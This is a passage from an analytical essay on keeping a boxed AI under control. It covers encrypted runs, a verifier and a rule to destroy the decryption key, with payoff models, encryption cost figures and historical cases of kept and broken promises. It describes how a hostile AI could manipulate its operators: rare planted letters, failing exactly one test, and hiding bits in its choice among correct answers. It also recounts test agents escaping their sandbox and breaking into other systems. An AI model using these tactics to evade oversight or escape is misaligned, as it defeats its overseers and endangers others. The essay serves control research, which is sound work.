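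*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody build. The government could announce that it will never pay for dams there, but once houses are standing, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams.

In a simplified form of their argument, *x* is what people do first, *π* is what the government does later, and *S*(*x*, *π*) is how well things turn out. A government that decides late takes *x* as given and chooses *π* so that

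∂*S*/∂*π* = 0.

A government that could fix *π* in advance would allow for its effect on *x*, and would choose

∂*S*/∂*π* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*π*) = 0.

The extra term is the policy's effect on people who expect it. A government that decides late leaves the term out, because by then nothing can change *x*. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), this result is striking because it requires neither a conflict between the government and its citizens nor any unforeseen event. The academy traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this research, which turned economists' attention from single decisions to the design of institutions.

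In the box, *x* is what the AI writes (perhaps a letter, if it expects a reader), and *π* is whether the operators read rejected outputs. Once the verdict arrives, the operators can't change what the AI wrote, so they no longer have a reason to consider how their policy affects it. The comparison is imperfect because a builder can watch the government, while a boxed AI knows only what its training data and reference material reveal about its operators. Still, an AI trained on much of the internet may have a good idea of how often institutions break their promises.

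### A model of the temptation

Suppose that the verifier has just said no and the key still exists. Let *p* be the chance that the rejected output was sound, *v* its value to the institution if so, and *d* the loss that the institution itself would bear if the output is harmful. Let *c* be the chance that somebody catches the institution reading it, and *k* the penalty. An institution that cares only about its average gain keeps its promise if

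*pv* < (1 − *p*)*d* + *ck*.

Bayes' rule gives *p*. Suppose the verifier rejects 20% of sound outputs and 99.9% of harmful ones, and the operators believed before the run that half of all outputs would be sound. Then 10% of runs produce a sound output that the verifier rejects, and 49.95% produce a harmful one that it rejects, so

*p* = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.4995) ≈ 17%.

If the operators instead believed that 95% of outputs would be sound, the same calculation would give 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04995), or about 79%. The table compares the two cases, assuming a sound output is worth $10 billion and a harmful one would cost the institution $20 billion.

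| | 50% sound beforehand | 95% sound beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rejected output is sound (*p*) | 17% | 79% |
| Expected gain from reading it (*pv*) | $1.67 billion | $7.92 billion |
| Expected loss from reading it ((1 − *p*)*d*) | $16.66 billion | $4.16 billion |
| Expected penalty needed (*ck*) | None | About $3.8 billion |

In the first case the institution keeps its promise without outside pressure, but in the second it needs an expected penalty of about $3.8 billion, which means a penalty of $38 billion if it has a 10% chance of being caught. At these values, operators are tempted to keep the key when they believe more than about 91% of outputs are sound. The institutions with the most faith in their AI are therefore the most likely to break the rule. If several people can use the key, the most optimistic of them may decide for everyone.

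A more accurate verifier would help. If it rejected only 10% of sound outputs, the promise would hold unaided even in the second case, but only barely. False rejections waste good answers and also give the operators a reason to doubt every rejection.

In the second case, the institution might make the promise because a regulator would otherwise forbid the run. About 76% of runs produce a sound output that passes, so permission is worth about $7.6 billion to the institution. Keeping the promise costs it only about $0.9 billion per run on average, since most runs pass and some of the rejected outputs would have done harm. The institution therefore gains by making the promise, even though it would rather not keep it after a rejection.

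These figures are for an AI whose behaviour is fixed. An AI that wanted people to read its letters would do best to write them rarely. It could write a harmful letter in just under 9% of runs, chosen at random, and good answers in the rest. The operators would then still gain on average by reading what the verifier rejected, even though about a third of what they read would be letters.

The model also leaves out harm to people outside the company. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so *d* stays at about $20 billion even if the harm to society is $2 trillion. In the second case, reading the rejected output would then cost society more than $400 billion on average, against an expected gain to the company of less than $8 billion. The same limit weakens the penalty, because a company worth $30 billion can't pay a fine of $38 billion. The manager who makes the decision might lose only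 their job.

### What an encrypted run costs

How much encryption slows the AI affects *v*, but the published figures differ. The LessWrong post that suggested dividing the decryption key among countries gives a slowdown of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times for homomorphic encryption. It also gives a time of about nine seconds for multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers. An ordinary processor takes about a nanosecond, so that is a slowdown of about nine billion times, far above the post's own range and close to Christiano's guess in 2010. The nine-second figure is out of date. Zama's software does the same multiplication in a fraction of a second on a large server, but that is still roughly a hundred million times slower than multiplying unencrypted numbers.

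The lower range makes sense for neural networks, where a single operation can handle all the numbers packed into a ciphertext. In the post's comparison, a published encrypted network for recognising handwritten digits took 1.8 seconds per image, while an unencrypted one on a laptop took 0.9 milliseconds. The encrypted network was about 2,000 times slower, although the two ran on different machines and the task is tiny. Encryption would probably slow a proof checker much more, because it needs exact arithmetic and can't do as much work in parallel.

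The post also gives a formula in which computing time doubles with every step added to the longest chain of dependent operations. This is wrong for modern schemes. Each encrypted multiplication enlarges the small errors that hide the data, and if the errors grow too large, decryption fails. Gentry's 2009 construction solves this with bootstrapping, which runs the decryption procedure under encryption and produces a fresh ciphertext with small errors. A refresh takes the same time however long the computation has run, so total computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. In 2012 Gentry, Shai Halevi and Nigel Smart proved that when a computation has enough parallel work, the slowdown per operation needs to grow only very slowly as the encryption gets stronger.

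Multi-party computation is faster, but between real machines it slows a program far more than the threefold slowdown in the Game of Life demonstration. In 2023 Ye Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, a small language model, across three servers and needed about five minutes per token (a word or part of one). A single graphics card produces a token in a few hundredths of a second, so their method was about 10,000 times slower. Distance adds further delay. If a program has a million multiplications that each depend on the one before, and the parties exchange messages after each one, signals travelling at the speed of light take about 3 seconds in total between machines a kilometre apart, and over 18 hours between opposite sides of the Earth.

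A run that would cost $1,000 without encryption might cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion or more with it. Only institutions with extremely valuable questions would pay this, so *v* will be high almost every time an institution decides whether to keep the key. The money already spent should not affect that decision, but it may influence a manager who would have to explain a billion-dollar run that produced no usable output.

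The promise would be easier to keep if runs were cheap, because the institution could try again. In the second case, it needs 1.3 runs on average to get an output that passes. If each run costs $1 billion and there is no hurry, a rejected output is worth at most $1.3 billion to the institution, not $10 billion, and it would keep its promise even without a penalty for breaking it. But the operators must destroy the AI along with the key, so they could try again only if they had prepared several encrypted copies before the first run, each with its own key and random numbers, and then destroyed the original. Trying again doesn't help if the verifier's specification contains a mistake, because the verifier will reject the next sound answer for the same reason.

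### Rivals, emergencies and governments

Competition makes the risk look smaller to an institution that believes a rival will soon obtain and read a similar output. If there is a 50% chance that the rival would cause the same harm anyway, the institution counts only half of the expected loss as its own doing. In the second case, this raises the penalty needed from $3.8 billion to $5.8 billion. The rival can reason the same way, so both may read outputs that each would have preferred nobody to read.

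Emergencies raise *v*, the value of a working output. Even when the operators expect only half of outputs to be sound, the promise to destroy the key fails once *v* passes $100 billion. A treatment that ended a pandemic would be worth far more than that to a government, since the International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world over $12 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. Officials would be strongly tempted by a rejected design with a 17% chance of working, and those who argued for using it might only want to help patients.

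A government can also pressure someone else's key holder. It can threaten to prosecute a company for destroying the key, which adds a penalty on the other side of the inequality. A court can order a company to preserve data it would normally delete, as a US court did with OpenAI's chat logs in 2025. If the government runs the box itself, it can change the law that contains the rule. A court can't order anyone to hand over a destroyed key, but the parties in a multi-party scheme still have their shares when the check's verdict arrives, and an order could reach them before they delete anything.

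### Devices for keeping the promise

Schelling's 1984 list, reproduced on the quotation page *Thomas Schelling*, includes two ways for people to stop themselves from driving. They can throw their car keys into the darkness, or give them to a friend, who might give them back.

If the institution destroys the full key before the run and keeps only a restricted key, *p*, *v* and *d* no longer matter after a rejection. But this only stops the institution from changing its mind later. An institution that has done the calculation above knows from the start that a hidden copy of the full key would be worth about $0.9 billion per run on average in the second case, before any penalty. It may therefore keep such a copy during the set-up, so outsiders would need to take part in that stage.

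Outside custody resembles giving the keys to a friend. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who wants a house for $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. However, Schelling points out that the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

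An institution could do the same with its custodians. If it needs 60 pieces of the key and expects to gain $3.8 billion by reading the output, it can offer each of 60 custodians up to $63 million. With more custodians, it could still offer the same total, but the offer would be harder to keep secret. Schelling suggests a better kind of third party, a firm that handles many such contracts and whose business depends on never renegotiating any of them. He also describes agents whose instructions nobody can change in time, such as a buyer whose board of directors can't meet for several months. A custodian of the key could use a device that deletes its piece seconds after the output fails the check, before anyone can call a meeting.

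*Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026) raises the question of how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, the one who told them to tie him up or the one who tells them to let him go. A technician whose director says "delete the key" on Monday and "wait" on Tuesday has the same problem, and employees normally follow the later instruction. The founding rules could settle this by stating that no later order counts, or by keeping the custodians from hearing one. Elster's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) notes that Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears as well as having himself tied to the mast. A custodian's device that accepts only a verdict bit would have much the same effect as the wax.

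Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, observes that the law doesn't enforce promises people make to themselves, because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. A penalty also needs someone with a reason to enforce it. Nobody else has a reason to check whether a man does the twenty push-ups he vowed to do before breakfast, but the army has its own interest in holding a recruit to his contract.

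A destruction rule that a company adopts by itself is a vow of the first kind. To give it force, the company would have to make the promise to people who would suffer if the promise were broken, such as its insurers or a foreign government. Elster quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". He considers this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions. In practice, a regulator would probably impose the rule on a company, or a cautious founder would impose it on successors.

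Penalties are also hard to enforce because reading a file leaves few traces. Schelling notes that people can stake their reputation on a promise only if others can observe the outcome. A company that suddenly sells a new drug may have to explain where it came from, but one that reads a rejected proof can present the argument as its own mathematicians' work. Large rewards for informers would raise *c*, since a company is unlikely to use a valuable result without several employees knowing its source. In his 1982 lecture, Schelling considered similar rewards for reporting smokers who break a vow to quit, but disliked how much this would resemble criminal law.

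Elster's list of devices also includes delay and ignorance of the tempting option. Delay helps prevent rash acts, which is why some legislatures require two readings of a bill. Here it would work against the operators' aim, because each day between the verdict and the deletion gives them more time to find a reason to keep the key.

Withholding the details of a rejection from the operators is more useful. Suppose the verifier runs a hundred tests and rejects any output that fails even one. Reporting how many tests an output passed would help the operators improve the verifier. But suppose also that 90% of rejected sound outputs fail only one test, while just 5% of rejected harmful outputs do. Even in the first case in the table, learning that a rejected output passed 99 tests would then raise the chance that it is sound from 17% to 78%. Without that information, the institution would keep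 its promise to destroy the key even if there were no penalty for breaking it. With it, the institution would keep the promise only if the expected penalty were at least about $3.5 billion. A hostile AI that knew this would try to fail exactly one test.

The verifier should therefore release only the verdict bit, with no score or error message. The operators then can't tell an output that nearly passed from nonsense, so they learn little about how to improve the next run. They can recover some of this information by testing the verifier beforehand on outputs from people and programs they trust.

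### The case for discretion

In the second case, a rigid rule makes the operators destroy a sound result in 19% of all runs. If that result is a vaccine, people may die because of one badly written test.

Whether society should want the rule depends on *V*, the value to society of a sound output, and *D*, the damage from a harmful one. Reading a rejected output is worthwhile on average if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*. In the first case, *V* must be more than about five times *D*, and in the second, more than about a quarter of *D*. Someone who trusts the AI and fears only moderate harm could therefore break the rule for unselfish reasons. The argument for the rule is strongest when the possible harm has no clear limit, as with an AI that might escape human control, or when the operators' trust in the AI may be misplaced.

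Schelling was unsure that the earlier self always deserves to win. He describes a film of *Moby-Dick* in which Captain Ahab begs his sailors not to cauterise his wounded leg, and they hold him down while the blacksmith does it. Schelling at first thought this was an easy case, since he would thank the sailors afterwards if he were Ahab. Then he noticed that he was judging without facing the hot iron. People who write a destruction rule in a year without an epidemic are in a similarly comfortable position.

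Schelling also worried that the facts might change after someone made a commitment. A smoker who has arranged a heavy penalty for smoking might learn that he is dying of something else, or that a harmless tobacco has come on the market. Schelling asked whether anyone could design a way out of a commitment meant to be inescapable. He left the question open, and thought that only experience could show whether people would be better off with the power to bind themselves.

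The economics paper *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) models the same trade-off. It considers people who value freedom because they expect to learn something useful about their own needs, but who also expect to be tempted to overspend. The best arrangement in the model always includes a minimum level of saving, and under certain conditions no other restriction is needed. By analogy, the operators of a box could make it an absolute rule that nobody reads a rejected output, and leave their other decisions open. After a rejection, they could still choose whether to pay for another run, ask an easier question, or write a better verifier for the next AI.

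The operators could go further and add an emergency clause. Kydland and Prescott point out that a rule can depend on events, as long as people can observe them. The verifier could have two tests, a strict one for normal times and a looser one for use if an outside health authority has declared an epidemic before the run begins. The operators could then accept more risk when the benefits are larger, without letting anyone judge a particular rejected output.

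A panel that could grant exceptions afterwards would be even more flexible, but it would need a working key, and the institution would direct all its persuasion at the panel. Institutions that expected the panel to rescue them would likely also start expensive runs with carelessly built verifiers, just as people build on the flood plain when they expect a dam. The panel would then regularly receive rejected outputs that were probably sound, each with a good case for an exception, and a hostile AI would need only one exception to reach a reader.

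## Have institutions kept promises to destroy or withhold something valuable?

There is no public record of anyone running an AI under the destruction rule, but institutions have promised to destroy or withhold other things that they or others later wanted. If the previous section's model of temptation is right, we should expect institutions to break such promises when the thing turns out to be valuable and the penalty for breaking them is small. Seven cases provide a rough test of this prediction, although none closely resembles the boxed AI.

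### The smallpox virus

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or sent them to one of two official stores, which are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a state laboratory in Siberia. In 1990 the US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, promised that the United States would destroy its collection once scientists had sequenced the virus's genome, which they had done by 1994.

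According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, the WHO first scheduled the destruction of the smallpox virus for 1993, then postponed it under pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which wanted the virus for research in case the disease came back. The next dates were June 1995, June 1999 and the end of 2002. In 2002 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO member states, let both laboratories keep the virus for research and set no new date. In 2007 it asked for a major review of that research in time for the 2011 assembly, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019).

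KFF, a US health policy organisation, summarises press reports of two days of heated debate at the 2011 meeting. The United States and Russia, which have the virus, led the campaign to keep it, and Iran led the countries that wanted it destroyed. The Americans asked for five more years and got three. MyJoyOnline notes that the assembly had been discussing the question since 1986. It could not agree on a date for destroying the virus in 2014 either, and the subject was back on the agenda in 2019. PHM's *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by a network of health campaigners, quotes the outcome of a WHO board meeting in early 2024, where the board noted the latest report and members asked for regular inspections of the two laboratories.

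Both laboratories still have the virus. The WHO would have to set a date for destroying it, but the United States, one of the two holders, left the organisation in January 2026.

One reason the Americans changed their minds was that a defector in the 1990s described a Soviet programme that had produced smallpox by the tonne for weapons, which suggested that others might have secret stocks. In 1999 a panel of the US Institute of Medicine also listed research that would need the live virus, and President Clinton came out against destruction soon afterwards. The research has produced results, including the drug tecovirimat, which US regulators approved for smallpox in 2018. Many countries used smallpox vaccines and drugs against the related disease mpox, although tecovirimat did not speed recovery in two mpox trials in 2024. Supporters of destruction can point to the last smallpox death, in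 1978, of a photographer who worked above a virus laboratory in Birmingham, England.

Nobody had to break a binding rule to keep the virus, because the assembly that set the dates for destroying it also postponed them. The two countries with the most to lose were among the assembly's most influential members. The same problem would arise with a boxed AI if the key holder sat on the committee that decides when to delete the key.

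The case also shows how hard it is to get rid of every copy. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found six vials from the 1950s that were not on any inventory. Two contained live smallpox virus. The CDC destroyed them within eight months, in front of WHO observers. It had hundreds of other samples, so this was easy to agree to. By 2017, a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. The smallpox genome is public, so a skilled laboratory could probably rebuild smallpox the same way. Similarly, the operators of a boxed AI could repeat a run if they still had the AI.

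Of the seven cases, this one most closely resembles a destruction rule that the people who made it keep postponing. The main difference is that the laboratories know exactly what is in their freezers and have decades of experience storing it, while the key holder would be deciding about a message that nobody has read.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and obliges its members to destroy any chemical weapons they have, according to Chemistry World's *World’s declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job*. The United States joined that year with nearly 28,000 tonnes. The treaty allowed ten years for destruction, and the US obtained a five-year extension, missed that deadline too, and then committed to finishing by the end of September 2023.

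The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons on 7 July 2023, when a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last munition, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2023), whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty. In its *Statement by the High Representative on the complete destruction of chemical weapons* (2023), the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) praises the United States for finishing ahead of schedule. The work was finished before the final deadline but sixteen years after the original one.

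The delay arose partly because people who lived near the depots objected to incinerators and Congress told the Army to look for other methods at two of the sites. A wish to keep the weapons had little to do with it. The programme cost tens of billions of dollars. Congress had ordered the Army to destroy most of the stockpile in 1985, long before the treaty. HDIAC, a US defence information centre, calls the stockpile obsolete, and some of the rockets leaked. In the previous section's model, the value of keeping the weapons was close to zero, and guarding them cost money every year.

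Outside inspection also worked unusually well. Each country declared its stockpile, and OPCW inspectors counted the munitions and watched their destruction. An inspector who watches a machine cut up a shell knows that the shell is gone, which nobody can know about a file. In *Statement on Completing the Destruction of the United States Chemical Weapons Stockpile*, Biden (2023) calls the elimination of these stockpiles the first time an international body has verified the destruction of a whole category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

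Destroying a declared stockpile doesn't prove that a country has given up all its chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. The following March, a former Russian spy was poisoned in England with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) also lists Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan as remaining outside the treaty.

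The owner eventually kept this promise, but it no longer wanted what it had promised to destroy and could not easily copy it. With a rejected output, the owner would have something it wanted and could easily copy. Whoever runs a box could still adopt the legal arrangement, in which the owner has a duty to other governments and the inspectors don't work for the owner.

### When a court forbids deletion

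OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that it will erase a chat from its systems within 30 days after they delete it, unless the law requires it to keep the chat. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles, argued that users' chats might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete.

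OpenAI called this an overreach and objected at once. Judge Wang refused within days to reconsider, because she thought it was too early to weigh the burden on the company against the value of the evidence (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). A second judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's next attempt on 26 June (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025). He considered it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they have been infringing copyright.

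OpenAI's duty to preserve ChatGPT output ended with a deal between the two sides, which the court approved on 9 October with effect from 26 September, according to Mealey's *OpenAI, News Plaintiffs Reach Agreement Ending ChatGPT Output Preservation* (2025). However, Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reported that the chats already saved would remain accessible and that OpenAI also had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged. In an update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was still storing a limited set of chats from April to September, which only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

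In this case, the institution wanted to keep its promise, and a court stopped it. The case is therefore a poor test of whether institutions resist temptation, but its mechanics closely match those of the destruction rule, since both involve deleting digital data on a fixed schedule. A box would be at least as vulnerable to a court order. If an AI had done some harm, or an investor had lost money on a failed run, the rejected output might be evidence in a lawsuit, and a judge who did not yet know what it contained could reasonably order it kept until the parties had argued about it.

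The order did not affect some business customers, because under their contracts OpenAI never stored their questions or the model's answers. Operators of a boxed AI could similarly destroy the full key before the run and keep only a restricted key. A court could still order them to keep the encrypted file, but it couldn't order anyone to read it.

After the case, Maatman and colleagues, who are lawyers for employers and other companies, recommended building systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. They sum up the orders in the phrase "segregation beats destruction". A company that followed this advice when designing a box would add a way to pause the key's destruction, which the box must not have. Its lawyers might insist on it anyway, because a company that deliberately deletes evidence when it expects a lawsuit can face severe penalties.

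### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required before the company went further. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

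Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the stricter safeguards are now in the second group. Its main stated reason is that the risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

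Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they did not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either, even after a long laboratory trial. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since a RAND study described the strictest level of protection against model theft as "currently not possible".

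Williams and Freund mention another of Anthropic's arguments in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Reaching a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. The operators of a box would have a similar reason to write a lenient verifier, because they lose the output if the verifier rejects it.

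Williams and Freund also set out the critics' case. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious. Publishing a report that finds the risk too high but justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. Other companies copied the original policy and may now copy the retreat. Anthropic itself will mostly grade its new goals and risk reports. Some people felt misled because the company had let them believe the promise was binding.

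Anthropic's promise to pause was never quite unconditional. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second extended the exception to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would not have kept. They point out that the retreat did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

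I find this persuasive as a defence of Anthropic's candour, but it is bad news for voluntary destruction rules.

Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to act on it, once it could foresee what it might lose by keeping it. An institution with a boxed AI could likewise rewrite its rule between runs, when there is no rejected output that anyone could be accused of wanting. Semafor quotes a defender of the new policy who contrasts its flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", the image Elster took from the story of Ulysses.

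In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and in November it did. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

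Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, then nine months later held back its products without having promised to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, while criticism from AI safety researchers was mounting. Restraint may therefore have cost the company less than we would expect from the model of temptation, at least for the first few days. But the company still has the models and can release them whenever it likes. Outsiders would notice a release, whereas they might never learn that somebody had decrypted a file.

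### Models that companies keep

Anthropic has made another promise that conflicts with the destruction rule. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of every model that it has publicly released or that is in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model again.

The company gave several reasons. Some users grow attached to a particular model, researchers can still learn from old ones, and the models themselves might have interests that matter morally. It was also concerned about safety, because in some of its tests, models that expected to be replaced had misbehaved to stop that from happening.

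The destruction rule also requires the operators to delete the AI. Anthropic could not do this to a released model without breaking its promise to keep such models. It could box a model that it had never released or used much internally, but that would exclude the models its staff understand best.

Anthropic appears to have kept its promise to preserve model weights so far. This is not surprising, because storage is cheap, the weights may be useful, and keeping them doesn't help any competitor. A promise to preserve something is also easier to check than a promise to destroy it, because the company can prove that it still has a model by running it.

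An institution that withholds something but keeps a copy can reverse its decision, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many people liked the older model's warm manner, and some described losing it as losing a friend. After they protested online, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced within about a day that paying subscribers would get it back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with two weeks' notice, when by its own count only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

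OpenAI had never promised to destroy GPT-4o or withhold it from the public, so bringing it back broke no commitment. The case still shows how little pressure it can take to reverse a decision when reversing it is easy. The protesters had no legal claim, and most paid about $20 a month. If OpenAI had deleted the weights on 7 August, no protest could have restored the model. But the users knew what they were missing. Few people would campaign for a rejected output that nobody had seen, unless they believed it contained a cure.

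### Warnings at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The test environment was a simple, unencrypted AI box. Several people saw signs of trouble before the break-in.

The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes emails in which two employees warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said nothing changed. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously but recognises that it needs to move faster.

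The later warnings came from the tests themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence, and Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) adds the June alert.

- In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another, neither of which they were supposed to be able to do.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the agents' messages and decided that the test did not need to stop.
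- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident, repaired the service and let testing resume. The people in charge did not know what the messages meant.
- On 19 July, another alert led to a wider investigation, and OpenAI began to stop the tests. By then the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week.

The decision to stop came 54 days after the first sighting. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight".

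Hindsight matters here, because a large company gets many alerts and nobody writes a report about the ones that staff rightly ignored. OpenAI also hadn't published a rule that such an alert must end a test, so the staff on call broke no promise. But on 27 June they were in nearly the same position as a key holder who has just seen a verdict of no. They had a warning and a valuable test in progress, and they chose to continue. An automatic destruction rule would remove that choice, and a verdict bit would be harder to misread than an alert about odd messages.

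Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, so it still has them. It may need them to understand what went wrong. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. If a failure is serious enough that people want an AI destroyed, investigators will probably want everything preserved.

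Outsiders know most of this because OpenAI chose to publish it. Anthropic had reported a similar incident. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, the computer scientist James Mickens calls both companies' explanations plausible but hard to verify. He also asks how anyone can ensure that companies really use the safeguards available to them. The same question would apply to a company that said it had deleted a key.

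### What went with promises kept and broken

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might help or hinder a promise.

| Case | Outcome | Outside inspection | Legal force | A rival with the same thing | Value of keeping or using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Destruction postponed since 1993 | Yes, of how safely the laboratories store it | Weak, since the assembly can move its own dates | Yes | High for research |
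| US chemical weapons | Destroyed, sixteen years late | Yes, of the destruction itself | A treaty and US law | Yes, but Russia was destroying its declared stock too | Low |
| Deleted ChatGPT chats | Deletion suspended for over four months | By the court | The law required keeping them | No | High for the publishers |
| Anthropic's pause | Promise withdrawn before use | Very little | None | Yes | High |
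| Anthropic's old weights | Kept so far, as promised | None | None | No | Some, and it favours the promise |
| GPT-4o | Withdrawn, restored, withdrawn again | None | None | Similar products | High for some users |
| OpenAI's test environment | Tests continued despite warnings | None until afterwards | None specific to the tests | Yes | High, because of the release schedule |

The chemical weapons case is the only one in which an institution destroyed what it had promised to destroy. There were inspectors and a treaty, but the owner was also glad to be rid of the weapons. The smallpox laboratories have also had inspectors for decades, and they still hold the virus. Inspection seems to help people carry out a decision to destroy something, but to give them little reason to make that decision.

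The law can help or hinder a promise to destroy something. Legal obligations pushed the US Army to finish destroying its chemical weapons, but a court order stopped OpenAI from deleting user chats. A legislature that wanted a destruction rule to remain enforceable would have to explicitly exempt the key from preservation orders, and courts might resist an exemption that let companies destroy evidence of their own failures.

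Rivalry weakened Anthropic's promise and gave both smallpox laboratories a reason to keep their stocks of the virus. The chemical weapons treaty bound both sides, so neither had to disarm alone. This fits Anthropic's argument that its stricter safeguards make sense only if other developers adopt them. The most consistent factor was whether the holder still expected to benefit from what it had promised to destroy or withhold. When it did, as with the virus and the most advanced models, it looked for a way to keep its options open and usually found one.

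These patterns are suggestive at best. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and there are only seven cases. In the chemical weapons case, nearly everything favoured keeping the promise, so it can't show which condition made the difference. Five of the cases come from two companies within about a year and a half. Even if all seven promises had been kept and the cases were a random sample from a large pool, a true promise-keeping rate of 65% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

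The cases in the table are a biased sample because they come from written accounts, and people write about delays, lawsuits and escapes. A company that quietly deletes something on schedule, or quietly keeps a copy, doesn't make the news. The key ceremonies described earlier resemble the box more closely than anything in the table, but they can't show how often such promises are kept either, because nobody can tell whether the participants kept copies.

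Almost all of these cases also test only the version of the scheme in which somebody can still change course under pressure. The exception involves customers whose chats OpenAI never stored, so the court had none of their chats to preserve.

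## How can the AI still influence people?

If the encryption holds, the verifier has no flaws, and the operators destroy the key after every rejection, people learn only whether the AI's output passed the check and, if it did, what the output contains. This is far less communication than the gatekeepers in the AI-box experiments had to withstand. But an accepted output can still contain a message, and a rejection can change what the operators do next.

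### Choosing among correct answers

In an edit to *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano warned that when a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to provide. If *N* different outputs would pass the verifier, the choice among them can convey up to

log₂ *N*

bits. When the operators ask for the factors of 8,051 with the smaller one first, only one output passes. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the choice conveys nothing. If they accepted the factors in either order, *N* would be 2, and the AI could use the order to send one bit.

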